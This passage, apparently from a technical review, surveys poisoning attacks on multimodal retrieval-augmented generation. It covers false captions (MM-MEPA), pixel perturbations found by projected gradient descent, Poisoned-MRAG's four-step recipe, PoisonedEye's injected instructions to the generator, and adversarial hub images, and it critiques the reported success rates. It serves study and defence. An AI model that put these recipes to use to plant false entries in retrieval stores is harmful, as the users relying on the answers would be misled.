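| Stored pixels and stored text | Yang and colleagues | The attacker rewrites medical reports | Dirty-label, but hard for a non-specialist to spot |
| Stored text and visible image content, with optional pixel changes | Ha and colleagues | The attacker writes a false caption and makes an image to fit | Matched-pair |
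| Stored text | Liu and colleagues, "dirty-label" version | The attacker writes text that does not fit the image | Dirty-label |
| Stored text | Edemacu and Shokri | The attacker writes a false caption for an unaltered image | Usually dirty-label |
| Visible image content | Liang and colleagues | The attacker has no control over it | Text-unchanged, but with no pixel budget |
| Visible image content | Shereen and colleagues, version made with an image generator | The store holds only page images | Text-unchanged, but with no pixel budget |
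| The user's own image | *HV-Attack* | It stays the same | None of these, since the store is untouched |

The strict case is therefore rarer against RAG than the name "clean label" suggests. Liang and colleagues reviewed six earlier attacks on multimodal RAG and concluded that five of them induce the false answer mainly through text. The sixth, by Shereen and colleagues, targets a system without captions. Liang and colleagues had a reason to stress this gap, since their own attack fills part of it, but the evidence here supports them. No RAG attack in the table alters a captioned image within a pixel budget and leaves the caption unchanged.

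This is partly because the attacker in most of these studies can only add entries, and someone who adds a captioned image normally has to provide the caption. To attack such a store without changing the text, an attacker needs a less common kind of access. For example, a seller might replace the photo in an existing listing, or a photographer might supply pictures to an archive whose staff write the captions.

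The success rates published for "clean-label" attacks on RAG therefore come mostly from attacks in which the attacker also wrote the text, so they are of little use for estimating how often pixel changes alone would produce a false answer.

### Changing the text and leaving the image alone

The MM-MEPA attack is the reverse of a text-unchanged attack. The attacker can't alter any image but can edit the metadata, meaning captions, tags, descriptions and alt-text (the short description that web pages attach to an image). Edemacu and Shokri, who propose the attack, argue that this is realistic for shops, news archives and scientific collections, where the operator may control the images but let users or staff edit the text fields. The attacker can't inspect the retriever or the generator.

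They assume that the retriever scores an entry by combining two similarities:

$$\text{score}(q,I,t)=\alpha\,(e_q\cdot e_I)+(1-\alpha)\,(e_q\cdot e_t)$$

Here $e_q$, $e_I$ and $e_t$ are the embeddings of the question, the image and the text, all scaled to length 1, so each product is a cosine similarity. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the image counts. The attacker can't change the image, so the first term is fixed, and the attacker can raise the score only by writing text whose embedding is closer to the question's.

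Text that merely repeats the question might look out of place beside the picture, and an operator might check for that. The attacker therefore solves a problem with a constraint:

$$\max_{t}\; e_q\cdot e_t\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad e_I\cdot e_t\ge\tau$$

The attacker looks for the text closest to the question among those whose similarity to the image is at least τ. A higher τ makes the text fit the image better but leaves fewer texts to choose from.

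No one can search every possible sentence, so Edemacu and Shokri approximate the search. The language model GPT-4.1 mini writes a batch of candidate captions that all contain the false claim. The attacker embeds them, discards any that fall below τ, and keeps the one closest to the question.

Suppose the question is "What colour is the town hall's roof?", the photo shows a green roof, the attacker wants the answer "red", and τ is 0.25. The similarity scores here are invented. The caption "What colour is the town hall's roof? Red" scores 0.90 against the question but only 0.21 against the photo, which is below τ, so the attacker discards it. "The town hall and its famous red roof" scores 0.82 against the question and 0.29 against the photo, and "A stone building with a red roof" scores 0.64 and 0.31. Both pass, and the attacker uses the one about the famous roof because it is closer to the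 question.

Edemacu and Shokri tested this on 230 questions from MultimodalQA (MMQA) and 2,511 from WebQA, two standard collections of questions about images and text. They added one false caption per question and left the genuine entries in place. The generator received one entry for each MMQA question and two for each WebQA question. They counted a success whenever the model's final answer appeared word for word in the false caption. These are the results for four retrievers with the generator BLIP-2:

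| Retriever | MMQA: genuine image found before the attack | MMQA: false caption retrieved | MMQA: answer success | WebQA: genuine image found before the attack | WebQA: false caption retrieved | WebQA: answer success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 96.5% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 66.1% | 89.1% | 64.5% |
| FLAVA | 69.1% | 38.3% | 48.0% | 68.4% | 89.1% | 63.9% |
| OpenCLIP | 97.8% | 43.5% | 53.0% | 78.5% | 94.1% | 66.7% |
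| SigLIP | 15.2% | 86.5% | 91.6% | 15.7% | 11.4% | 25.4% |

The headline figures, over 91% on MMQA and 66% on WebQA, are the highest attack success rates on each dataset. The 91.6% comes from SigLIP, which found the genuine image for only 15.2% of MMQA questions even before the attack, so the genuine image rarely competed with the false caption. With the other three retrievers, the attack succeeded on about half the questions. A second generator, LLaVA, gave the attacker's answer less often in every pairing, reaching at most 73.3% on MMQA and 54.7% on WebQA.

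The success rates may also be too high. With CLIP on MMQA, the retriever returned the false caption for 40.4% of questions, but the attack counted as a success on 50.0%. The generator received only one entry per question, so it didn't receive the false caption for the other 59.6%. Unless the two rates cover different sets of questions, some answers counted as successes must have matched text in the false caption by coincidence. The gap is widest for SigLIP on WebQA, where the retrieval rate is 11.4% and the success rate is 25.4%. The baseline figures for the unpoisoned system don't include a success rate, so they don't show how often such coincidences occur.

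The drop in correct answers is firmer evidence. On WebQA, accuracy with CLIP, FLAVA and OpenCLIP fell from 34–40% to 4–8%, whichever generator answered. With OpenCLIP, the retriever returned a genuine image for 64.8% of questions during the attack and the false caption for 94.1%, so the generator must have received both for at least 58.9%. Yet BLIP-2 answered only 4.5% of questions correctly. This supports Zou and colleagues' assumption that a false entry can still work alongside genuine ones. But BLIP-2 and LLaVA date from 2023, and even without an attack they answered no more than 60% of the MMQA questions correctly. A stronger generator might detect that the photo contradicts the caption.

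By the definitions above, a caption that calls a green roof red is a dirty label. A person who looked at the photo would catch it, but an automatic comparison of the image and caption might not. On MMQA, the image-caption similarity scores for false captions overlapped heavily with those for genuine captions. One wrong word probably makes little difference to an embedding that summarises a whole sentence.

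Edemacu and Shokri prefer to alter text partly because, they argue, heavy changes to an image reduce its quality and make it easier for forensic software to detect. Liang and colleagues alter images because, they argue, operators already have good tools for filtering and fact-checking text. The two arguments apply to different kinds of database. An archive that curates its images but lets the public write captions is more exposed to MM-MEPA. A system that accepts images from anyone but writes its own captions gives MM-MEPA no text to edit, but attackers can still submit altered images.

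## How does a barely visible change raise an image's rank for a chosen query?

In the outdoor shop, the altered photo of the beach shelter outranked the tent because the photo's embedding had moved towards the customer's question. The embedding model computes the embedding from the photo, so the seller can't edit it directly. Instead, the seller has to find pixel changes that move the embedding towards the question but are too small for a person to notice.

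### The perturbation budget

A digital colour photo stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue. Each number is a whole brightness step between 0 and 255. The usual perturbation budget caps the change to every one of these numbers:

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty=\max_i\,|x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon$$

Here *x* is the original photo, *x′* is the altered one, and *i* runs over all the colour values. The symbol on the left is the ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity") distance, which is the largest change to any colour value. It doesn't depend on how many values change, so an attacker who has altered one value by 8 steps can alter all the others by 8 steps without increasing the distance.

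Models usually rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, which is why papers write budgets as fractions of 255.

| Budget (ε) | Most that a colour value may move | Share of the full range | Where a value of 120 may end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 8 steps | 3.1% | 112 to 128 |
| 16/255 | 16 steps | 6.3% | 104 to 136 |
| 32/255 | 32 steps | 12.5% | 88 to 152 |

Even a limit of 8/255 on the change to each colour value leaves an attacker many possible images. A photo of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for CLIP models, has 150,528 colour values. Most of them can take any of 17 settings within that limit, so the number of permitted versions of the photo has about 185,000 digits. Nearly all of these versions look like the original to a person.

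The budget only roughly measures how visible a change is. A change of 8 steps disappears in gravel or grass but may show faintly in a clear sky, and 32 steps can look like coarse grain. Some changes that nobody would notice also exceed the budget. For instance, shifting the whole photo one pixel to the left can change the values along sharp edges by far more than 32 steps. Researchers use the ℓ∞ limit mainly because it is simple to enforce and lets them compare attacks.

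### Why many small changes add up

Suppose a very simple model scores a photo by multiplying each colour value by a fixed weight and adding up the results. If the attacker changes each value $x_i$ by a small amount $\delta_i$, the score changes by

$$\Delta s=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\delta_i$$

Suppose an image has only four values, with weights of 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 in the score, and each value can move by at most 8 steps. Raising all four by 8 leaves the score unchanged because the positive and negative terms cancel. Raising the first and third by 8 and lowering the other two by 8 adds 4 to the score for each value, or 16 in total. The attacker gets the largest possible increase by moving every value as far as the limit allows, up if its weight is positive and down if its weight is negative.

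Now take the full photo, with 150,528 weights of equal size. To keep the scale fixed, let the squares of the weights add up to 1, as they did in the small example. Each weight then has a size of 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026. A single value that moves by 8/255 shifts the score by only 0.00008. But if all 150,528 values move in the helpful direction, the total is

$$\Delta s_{\text{aligned}}=n\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\cdot\varepsilon=\varepsilon\sqrt n=\frac{8}{255}\times 388\approx 12.2$$

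Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out, so their typical effect is ε, or about 0.03, regardless of how many values the photo has.

| Colour values in the image | Aligned changes of 8/255 | Random changes of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | 1.7 | 0.03 |
| 150,528 (a 224 × 224 photo) | 12.2 | 0.03 |

If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the picture, most ordinary photos in this model score between −1 and 1. A shift of 12.2 would therefore put almost any photo at the top of the ranking. A person comparing the original with the two altered versions would see equally faint noise in both.

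Real encoders differ from this model in several ways. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so no change to a photo can raise it by 12. The pixels also have unequal weights. The best total is ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, which falls towards 0.03 as the weight concentrates on a single value. If the weights follow a bell curve, a less extreme assumption, the total is still about 9.7. Very bright and very dark pixels can't change as far in one direction, since no value can go above 255 or below 0. Many systems also shrink a photo before they embed it, which averages neighbouring pixels and cancels changes in opposite directions.

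The largest difference is that a real encoder has no fixed weight for each colour value, because the effect of brightening one pixel depends on all the others. For any given photo, one can still compute the gradient, which lists how much the similarity score would change for a tiny increase in each colour value. These numbers act like the weights above, but only for small changes to the photo. Once the photo has changed a little, the gradient is different, and a direction that helped at first may stop helping.

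The gap between aligned and random changes carries over from the simple model. If the gradient's values follow a bell curve, aligned changes are about 310 times as effective as random ones, as long as the steps are small. Suppose random noise moves a photo's similarity to a question by 0.001, which an engineer might reasonably take as a sign that the encoder is stable. Aligned noise of the same strength would then be predicted to move it by about 0.3. The actual shift would be smaller once the gradient began to change, but in the shop example a gain of 0.17 was enough to move the shelter from second place to first.

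Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *DSPrompt* that poisoned entries score high because the encoder is very sensitive to small changes in its input, whereas genuine entries score high because their content is relevant.

An experiment outside retrieval gives an idea of how much such changes can affect a modern network. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) altered images within 8/255 to change how confident four vision-language models appeared, without changing any words in their answers. Before the attack, a correct answer had a higher confidence score than a wrong one in 72–83% of comparisons, based on the median of seven confidence measures. When the attacker knew which answers were correct, that share fell to 9% or less in all twelve combinations of model and test.

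### How projected gradient descent finds the changes

Because the gradient changes along the way, attackers take many small steps and recompute it after each one. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Turner and colleagues used to raise a classifier's loss. To raise an image's rank, the attacker uses it to increase the similarity between the image and the chosen question instead:

$$S(x)=\cos\big(E(q),E(x)\big)$$

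$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x S(x^{(t)})\big)\Big)$$

*E* is the embedding model, *q* is the question, and α is the step size. In each round, the attacker runs the current image through the encoder and computes the gradient, ∇S. The attacker then moves every colour value by α, upwards if its entry in the gradient is positive and downwards if it is negative. Only the sign matters because, as in the simple model, the ℓ∞ budget lets every value move equally far, so even a value with a weak effect may as well move the full distance.

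The last part is the projection, written Π. It moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the permitted range, and sets any value above 255 to 255 and any value below 0 to 0. In the following invented example, the budget is 8 steps and α is 3 steps. The two colour values start at 100 and 252, and the gradient has the same sign for both.

| Round | Sign of the gradient | First value | Second value |
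|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 100 | 252 |
| 1 | + | 103 | 255 |
| 2 | + | 106 | 255, back from 258 |
| 3 | + | 108, back from 109 | 255, back from 258 |
| 4 | − | 105 | 252 |

In round 4, the gradient has changed sign, so the attacker reverses part of the earlier change. An attack that took one large step couldn't make this correction.

The calculation uses fractional brightness values, but ordinary image files store only whole numbers, so saving the image rounds a value of 105.4 to 105. Rounding can't push the change over budget, because the original value and the limit are both whole numbers, but it can undo some of the gain in similarity. Careful experimenters therefore measure the saved file. Khanmohammadi and colleagues applied both limits after every step, saved the result as an 8-bit image and checked it again. They also kept the best valid image from the whole run, since the last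 one isn't always the best.

PGD requires the gradient, so the attacker needs a working copy of the encoder or of one similar enough for the changes to transfer. The attacker also has to know, or guess closely, what someone will ask, including any picture in the query.

### Poisoned-MRAG

*Poisoned-MRAG*, by Liu, Yuan and colleagues, is the fullest test of this method in multimodal RAG. It covers attacks on systems that answer questions about a photo, and its clean-label version is a matched-pair attack. Liang and colleagues cite the work under a newer title, *MRAG-Corrupter*, dated 2026. The figures below are from the March 2025 version.

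To get the answer "Buckingham Palace" for a visitor's photo of the White House, the attacker builds an entry in four steps:

1. Write a text that states the false answer, for example that the building in the photo is Buckingham Palace in London.
2. Copy the visitor's question into the text, so that its embedding lies closer to the question's.
3. Use an image generator to make a picture that matches the false text, here a picture of Buckingham Palace.
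4. Alter that picture with PGD, within the budget, so that it moves towards the combined embedding of the visitor's photo and question.

The first two steps follow Zou and colleagues' two-part method for text, and the third makes the entry "clean" in the looser sense. The copied question might look odd in a caption, but it isn't false.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues used two knowledge bases. One held 481,782 image-text pairs from InfoSeek, a collection of factual questions about photos. The other held 335,135 pairs from OVEN, where the task is to identify what a photo shows. They attacked 50 questions from each, adding five malicious pairs per question. The system retrieves three pairs for each question.

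On InfoSeek, the results depended on the budget as follows:

| Budget | Retrieval success | Answer success |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 89% | 74% |
| 32/255 | 97% | 94% |

The abstract's figure of up to 98% is the best result across all versions of the attack, including the one with mismatched images and text.

The retrieval figures, 89% and 97%, seem to be shares of the 150 retrieved entries, three for each of the 50 questions, rather than shares of the questions themselves. A share of 50 questions would have to be a multiple of 2%, and neither figure is. If so, 89% means that 16 or 17 of the 150 entries were genuine, and 97% means that 4 or 5 were.

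This would also explain why the smaller budget reduced false answers more than retrieval success. Retrieval success fell by 8 points, but the attacker failed to get the false answer on 13 questions, up from 3. If the 16 or 17 genuine entries were spread over different questions, one genuine entry was often enough to prevent the false answer. With only 50 questions, though, a result of 74% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 84%.

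The clean-label attack's answer success fell to about 30% in a test where the retriever returned more entries than the attacker had injected, so that at least one genuine entry always reached the generator. This also suggests that much of the attack's success came from leaving the generator with only injected entries to read. Zou and colleagues' assumption that a false entry will probably also work alongside genuine ones, which Edemacu and Shokri's results supported, does not hold well here.

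Liu, Lai and colleagues later reran the clean-label attack on InfoSeek as a baseline. Without a defence, a malicious entry ranked first for every question, but the generator gave the attacker's answer for only 60% of them. They counted only whether a malicious entry appeared, so genuine entries may have come second and third, which could explain part of the difference from the original 94%.

### How much do the pixels contribute?

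Both the pixel changes and the copied question raise an entry's rank, so the headline results can't show the effect of the pixels alone. Liu, Yuan and colleagues separated the two with ablations, which remove one part of a method and measure how much worse it does. They also tested Corpus Poisoning for comparison, an attack that in this set-up used neither the pixel changes nor the copied question. Each cell gives retrieval success first and answer success second.

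| | Question not copied into the text | Question copied into the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels unaltered | 1% / 2% | 31% / 28% |
| Pixels altered | 42% / 32% | 97% / 94% |

Altering the pixels raised retrieval success by 41 points when the text did not contain the question and by 66 points when it did. The altered pixels and the question in the text make each other more effective, so the pixels' share of the attack's success has no single value.

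The reason lies in how these systems combine an image with its text. Liu, Lai and colleagues describe a common method, in which the system adds the two embeddings and rescales the sum to length 1. If the image embedding *u*, the text embedding *v* and the question's embedding *q* all have length 1, the score of an entry is

$$\cos(q,\,u+v)=\frac{q\cdot u+q\cdot v}{\lVert u+v\rVert}=\frac{q\cdot u+q\cdot v}{\sqrt{2+2\,u\cdot v}}$$

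The top line adds the question's similarity to the image and its similarity to the text. Suppose the third-best genuine entry scores 0.75, so that a malicious entry has to beat 0.75 to reach the top three. With invented similarities, the four cases might look like this:

| Entry | Question and image | Question and text | Image and text | Score | In the top three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.42 | No |
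| Copied question only | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.68 | No |
| Altered pixels only | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.71 | No |
| Both parts | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.87 | Yes |

Either part alone brings the entry close to the threshold, and both together move it well past. Because thresholds differ between questions, some entries would pass with only one part, as 31% and 42% did in the experiment.

The formula's denominator shrinks as the image and text become less alike, so for the same numerator, a badly matched pair scores slightly higher than a well-matched one. A retriever of this kind therefore does not penalise an image whose embedding has drifted away from that of its own caption.

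### Other ways to divide the task

Other attacks give the pixels a more limited role. *PoisonedEye* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds only one poisoned pair for each target question, compared with five in *Poisoned-MRAG*. According to Liang and colleagues, the text in that pair relies on injected instructions that tell the generator what to answer. This may be why a single entry can be enough. An instruction can work even if the other retrieved entries contradict it, provided the generator follows it, while a false statement has to compete with the true statements in those entries. The pixels then only have to get one entry into the results.

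Zhang and colleagues also propose a version aimed at a whole class of questions, such as all photos of one kind of scene. Liu, Lai and colleagues reran this version without a defence on two photo collections:

| Questions drawn from | Poisoned entry ranked first | Poisoned entry in the top three | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 82% | 88% | 81% |
| ImageNet | 71% | 89% | 63% |

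The entry reached the top three about equally often in both, but on ImageNet it took first place less often and changed fewer answers.

*Spa-VLM* (2025) describes an attack on systems that search by image and then use text to help rerank the results. Like *Poisoned-MRAG*, the attack adds five image-text pairs per question. Invisible noise in the image causes the image search to retrieve the pair. The text contains the false answer and is similar enough to the user's picture and question that the reranker keeps the pair.

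### What this implies for an attack on pixels alone

In a text-unchanged attack, the attacker can't copy the question into the caption, so the closest result in *Poisoned-MRAG* is the ablation without the copied question, with 42% for retrieval and 32% for answers. These figures are probably still too high for an attack that changes only the image, because the attacker in that ablation wrote the rest of the text, which stated the false answer. A caption written for another purpose will usually be less similar to the question and less likely to contain the answer the attacker wants.

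The attacker can partly make up for this by choosing an entry whose accurate caption already gives the wrong answer, as in the Buckingham Palace example. Such an entry is harder to find if the question is when the White House was built and the attacker wants the answer "1850", because the store would have to contain an accurate caption that includes that date and is attached to a photo the attacker can replace.

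An attacker who can only alter existing photos would need access to at least three suitable ones to fill all three places in the results. With fewer, genuine entries would also reach the generator, and answer success in *Poisoned-MRAG* fell steeply when that happened. A system that passes on only the top entry would be an easier target because the attacker would need only one photo.

How much a pixel change raises an image's rank probably depends most on the retriever's design. If the score combines image and text, the fixed caption limits the gain. In the weighted score that Edemacu and Shokri assume, if the image counts for 30% of the total, pixel changes that raise its similarity to the question by 0.4 raise the total by only 0.12. The same changes add the full 0.4 when the retriever compares the question with images alone, as in the outdoor shop.

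Screenshot retrieval systems are the clearest case because the picture of the page is the whole entry. Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025) added a single altered screenshot to such collections. When the questions came from the domain the attack was built for, the screenshot reached the top ten for 41.9% of them with the retriever DSE and 26.4% with ColPali. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 42% in the ablation, which counted only the top three, a harder target. But one image reached the results for many different questions here, while *Poisoned-MRAG* prepared five new entries for each question.

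## How can one image be retrieved for many different queries?

Researchers call an item a "hub" when it comes up for many unrelated queries, much as Zhuang and colleagues' altered screenshot did. Some hubs arise by accident, but attackers can make much stronger ones.

### Natural hubs

To find hubs, researchers run a large set of queries and count how often each stored item appears in the top *k* results. If 25,000 queries were spread evenly over 5,000 images, each image would rank first five times. Real counts are uneven, with a few items appearing often and others hardly ever. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) studies this as a general problem of high-dimensional data. An earlier paper, *Nearest Neighbors in High-Dimensional Data*, argues that the unevenness is inherent in such spaces under common assumptions, rather than specific to one dataset or algorithm.

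A little algebra shows which items become hubs. If the embeddings of *n* queries and of an item *x* all have length 1, the item's average similarity to the queries is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\cdot x \;=\; c\cdot x \;=\; \lVert c\rVert\cos(c,x),\qquad\text{where}\quad c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i$$

Here *c* is the centre, or average, of the query embeddings. Its length is the same for every item, so an item's average similarity to the queries depends only on how close it is to the centre. In a space with many dimensions, a query's scores for most items tend to be close together, so a slightly higher average similarity can decide an item's rank for many queries.

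*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) describes the region around the average of the stored embeddings as almost empty, and finds that a handful of embeddings inserted there can attract most queries. In that attack, the attacker writes embeddings directly into the database, which someone who can only upload images can't do.

### Making a hub on purpose

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, made hubs by altering pictures within a pixel budget. (They are a different group from the one behind *PoisonedEye*.) The attacker collects some sample queries, embeds them, scales each embedding to length 1 and takes the average. Any picture will do as the starting point, such as an advertisement. The attacker then alters it with PGD, using the average as the target:

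$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\cos\big(E(x+\delta),\,c\big)$$

By the formula above, bringing the image closer to *c* raises its average similarity to the sample queries. The attacker doesn't need to know which other images are in the store.

Zhang and colleagues ran their main test on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photos with five captions each. The store held 5,000 photos, and the 25,000 captions served as queries. They built each hub from 100 random captions, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 1,000 PGD steps, and repeated the experiment 100 times. The store contained no text, so the attack changed only images.

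With ImageBind, a model that embeds six kinds of data including images and text, a single hub was the top result for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions. The strongest natural hub was the top result for 102, about 20 times as many as it would get if the captions were spread evenly across the images. Here are the averages for four embedding models. The last two are versions of OpenCLIP, an open implementation of CLIP, with different network designs.

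| Model | Right photo first, before the attack | Right photo first, with the hub | Hub first | Hub in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 48.4% | 10.9% | 85.1% | 99.0% |
| AudioCLIP | 18.8% | 8.8% | 62.0% | 87.5% |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 48.5% | 11.3% | 84.4% | 98.9% |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 28.3% | 1.4% | 97.6% | 99.7% |

The damage depends heavily on how many results the system uses. One hub takes only one place, so it mostly pushes the other results down by one. With ImageBind, the right photo was in the top ten for 81.0% of captions before the attack and 79.8% afterwards. A generator that receives only the top result would lose the right photo for most queries where it used to receive it, while one that receives ten would nearly always still have it, alongside the hub. Zhang and colleagues tested only retrieval, so they did not measure the effect on a generator's answers.

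A smaller perturbation budget weakened the attack, but at 8/255 the hub still came first for 62.8% of captions. Raising the budget to 32/255 and 64/255 gave 90.5% and 91.5%, so an attacker has little reason to accept more visible noise.

### The gap between images and text

An unrelated picture can outscore a photo that shows exactly what the caption describes because of how models such as CLIP arrange their embeddings. *Mind the Gap* (2022) showed that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy completely separate regions of the shared space, a pattern now known as the modality gap. A photo of a tent is closer to "a tent" than to other phrases, but it is still far from all of them.

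In an invented example, each embedding has four numbers. The first is high for all text, the second is high for all ordinary photos, and the third and fourth stand for tents and stoves. The tent question is embedded as (3, 0, 4, 0) and the stove question as (3, 0, 0, 4).

| Stored image | Embedding | Score for the tent question | Score for the stove question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent photo | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 0.36 | 0 |
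| Stove photo | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.36 |
| Altered photo | (4, 3, 0, 0) | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The altered photo is retrieved for questions about both tents and stoves, although its embedding is related to neither. This happens because the embedding has moved towards the region where text embeddings lie, and all questions have that part of their embeddings in common.

Zhang and colleagues measured the same pattern in ImageBind:

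| What they compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A random image and all the captions | 0.014 |
| A random caption and the other captions | 0.219 |
| A random image and the other images | 0.292 |
| An image and its own caption | 0.311 |
| The altered image and the captions | 0.392 |
| The centre of the captions and the captions | 0.454 |

On average, the hub is closer to a caption than the correct photo is. The last figure is also the maximum possible, because an item's average similarity is highest when it lies exactly at the centre. The altered image reached about 86% of that maximum with no pixel value changed by more than 16 steps.

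Training gives the model little protection against this. Models of this kind learn to score matching pairs higher than mismatched ones. Averages of 0.311 for matching pairs and 0.014 for mismatched pairs easily meet that goal, even though 0.311 is a low score in absolute terms. An image unlike any in the training data can then score 0.39 with nearly every query. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) gives a similar explanation for the reverse case, where the queries are photos and the attacker adds a few optimised word fragments to a stored caption.

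The ImageBind figures also help explain why 100 sample captions are enough. If *m* is the length of the true centre, here 0.454, the average of *n* random captions should have a similarity to that centre of roughly

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+(1-m^2)/n}}$$

This gives 0.45 for one caption, 0.85 for ten and 0.98 for 100, so adding more captions beyond that helps little. The success rate in the experiments also levelled off at about 100 captions. Zhang and colleagues also tried aiming the hub at the caption closest to the centre instead of at the average. That hub came first for only 11.8% of captions, since even a very typical caption has details that the others don't share.

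The sample queries need to resemble what people will type. When Zhang and colleagues built the hub from captions of video clips, it came first for 35.8% of the MS COCO captions. A hub built from captions of sounds came first for 10.6%, and one built from the text of a bird photo dataset for 4.8%. An attacker who doesn't know what people search for on a site would therefore do much worse than the paper's main result, though a few example queries from a public demo might make up much of the difference.

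Researchers disagree about why the modality gap exists. *Mind the Gap* traces it to the networks, whose embeddings lie in a narrow cone even before training, and finds that training preserves the separation. In *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024), however, the gap appeared even when training began without one. That paper mainly attributes the gap to an imbalance of information, since a photo contains far more detail than its caption mentions. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), the mechanism has still not been fully explained.

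*Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that the gap mostly shrinks as the encoders grow, with a small rise among the largest. If hubs are so strong because of the gap, they may work less well on larger encoders, but testing this would require building hubs for models of several sizes.

### When the query is also an image

Hubs are weaker when people search by image. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 200 stored photos of birds, one per species, and 5,724 other bird photos as queries. With OpenCLIP-ViT, the hub came first for only 4.1% of queries, though it was in the top ten for 90.7%. With ImageBind, the figures were 5.5% and 87.7%. A randomly ranked photo would reach the top ten for 5% of queries, because the store held only 200 photos.

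Suppose someone in the invented example searches with a new tent photo, (0, 3, 2, 0). The stored tent photo scores 0.99 and the stove photo 0.74. The attacker's best general-purpose position is now midway between the two stored photos, at (0, 4, 1, 1). It scores 0.92, above the stove photo but below the tent photo. Zhang and colleagues conjecture much the same explanation, that images lie close to one another, so a good match scores high and is harder for the hub to outscore.

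The adversarial hub's lead over natural hubs is also smaller here. Where the attack was weakest, the adversarial hub came first only 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural hub, compared with 207 times as often for text queries with ImageBind. A visual search system that passes on only its top match is therefore fairly resistant to a single hub, but one that passes on ten photos will usually include the hub.

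### Hubs for one topic

The attacker can instead average only the queries on a chosen topic. An image that turns up everywhere is likely to attract attention, and a seller of camping gear doesn't need to reach people who are looking for pianos. Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of defining a topic with ImageBind. In the first, the topic was all the captions that contain a given word. In the second, they grouped the captions into 1,000 clusters by their embeddings, so "mountain climbing" and "camping" might be in the same cluster without sharing a word.

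| Kind of hub | First for captions on the topic | In the top ten for captions on the topic | First for other captions | In the top ten for other captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 28.6% | 61.7% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| One cluster | 100% | 100% | 8.6% | 18.4% |

Word hubs are weaker because captions that share a word may have little else in common, so their average isn't especially close to any of them. Cluster hubs always reached first place but were much more conspicuous, because they also ranked first for many captions outside their cluster. A cluster holds about 25 captions on average, but its hub ranked first for 8.6% of the whole set, or about 2,150 captions, some 20 times as many as the strongest natural hub.

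The perfect score also needs some caution because Zhang and colleagues built each word hub from every caption containing the word, leaving no unseen captions to test it on. They seem to have done the same with clusters. In a separate, more informative experiment, they took the sample queries from a different dataset and tested the hub on MS COCO captions from the same cluster. The hub ranked first for 91.1% of these captions when the samples described videos, 96.7% when they described sounds and 71.6% when they came from the bird dataset. An attacker who can only guess what people type can target a single topic more easily than all queries at once.

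In *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026) made topic hubs less conspicuous by penalising similarity to queries on other topics. They scored how widely the queries that retrieved each hub were spread, from 0 for all in one cluster to 1 for an even split among all clusters. General hubs scored 0.92 and topic hubs 0.06. However, they optimised the embeddings directly, so an attacker would still need to find an image that produces such an embedding.

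### Hubs for models the attacker can't inspect

All these results assume that the attacker has the embedding model. To test whether hubs transfer to another model, Zhang and colleagues made hubs using three of their four models and tried them on the fourth, with text queries from MS COCO.

| Model under attack | Transferred hub first | Transferred hub in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 76.9% | 98.2% |
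| OpenCLIP-ViT | 76.2% | 98.1% |
| AudioCLIP | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The two high figures are less impressive than they look because ImageBind uses OpenCLIP-ViT's image encoder, so when either was the target, the attacker already had the part that processes images. The two low figures are better evidence of what happens with an unfamiliar model, and there the attack barely worked. Zhang and colleagues reply that real systems rely on a fairly small number of encoders, so an attacker can often guess the right one. That is plausible for systems that use an unmodified public model, but they didn't test a model that its owner had trained further.

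An attacker without a similar model could still use a query-based attack, making a random change to the image, requesting the new embedding from the system and keeping the change if the similarity to the centre has risen. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 requests for each hub. The hubs came first for 0.7–5.0% of captions and reached the top ten for 15–23%, though results varied widely between hubs. The query-based attack worked much better than transfer for AudioCLIP and OpenCLIP-RN50, but it requires a great many requests and a system that reveals its embeddings.

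Zhang and colleagues also tested a sample application from Pinecone, which sells a database for embeddings. The application searches by image and uses a private variant of CLIP. They made hubs with the public OpenCLIP-ViT and added them to the same 200 bird photos. The hub came first for 7.5% of queries and was in the top five for 31.7%, compared with 61.0% in the top five when the attacker had the exact model, OpenCLIP-ViT. A hub can therefore work on a model its maker has never seen, at least when that model belongs to the same family as the one used to make the hub.

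### Medical images and unknown queries

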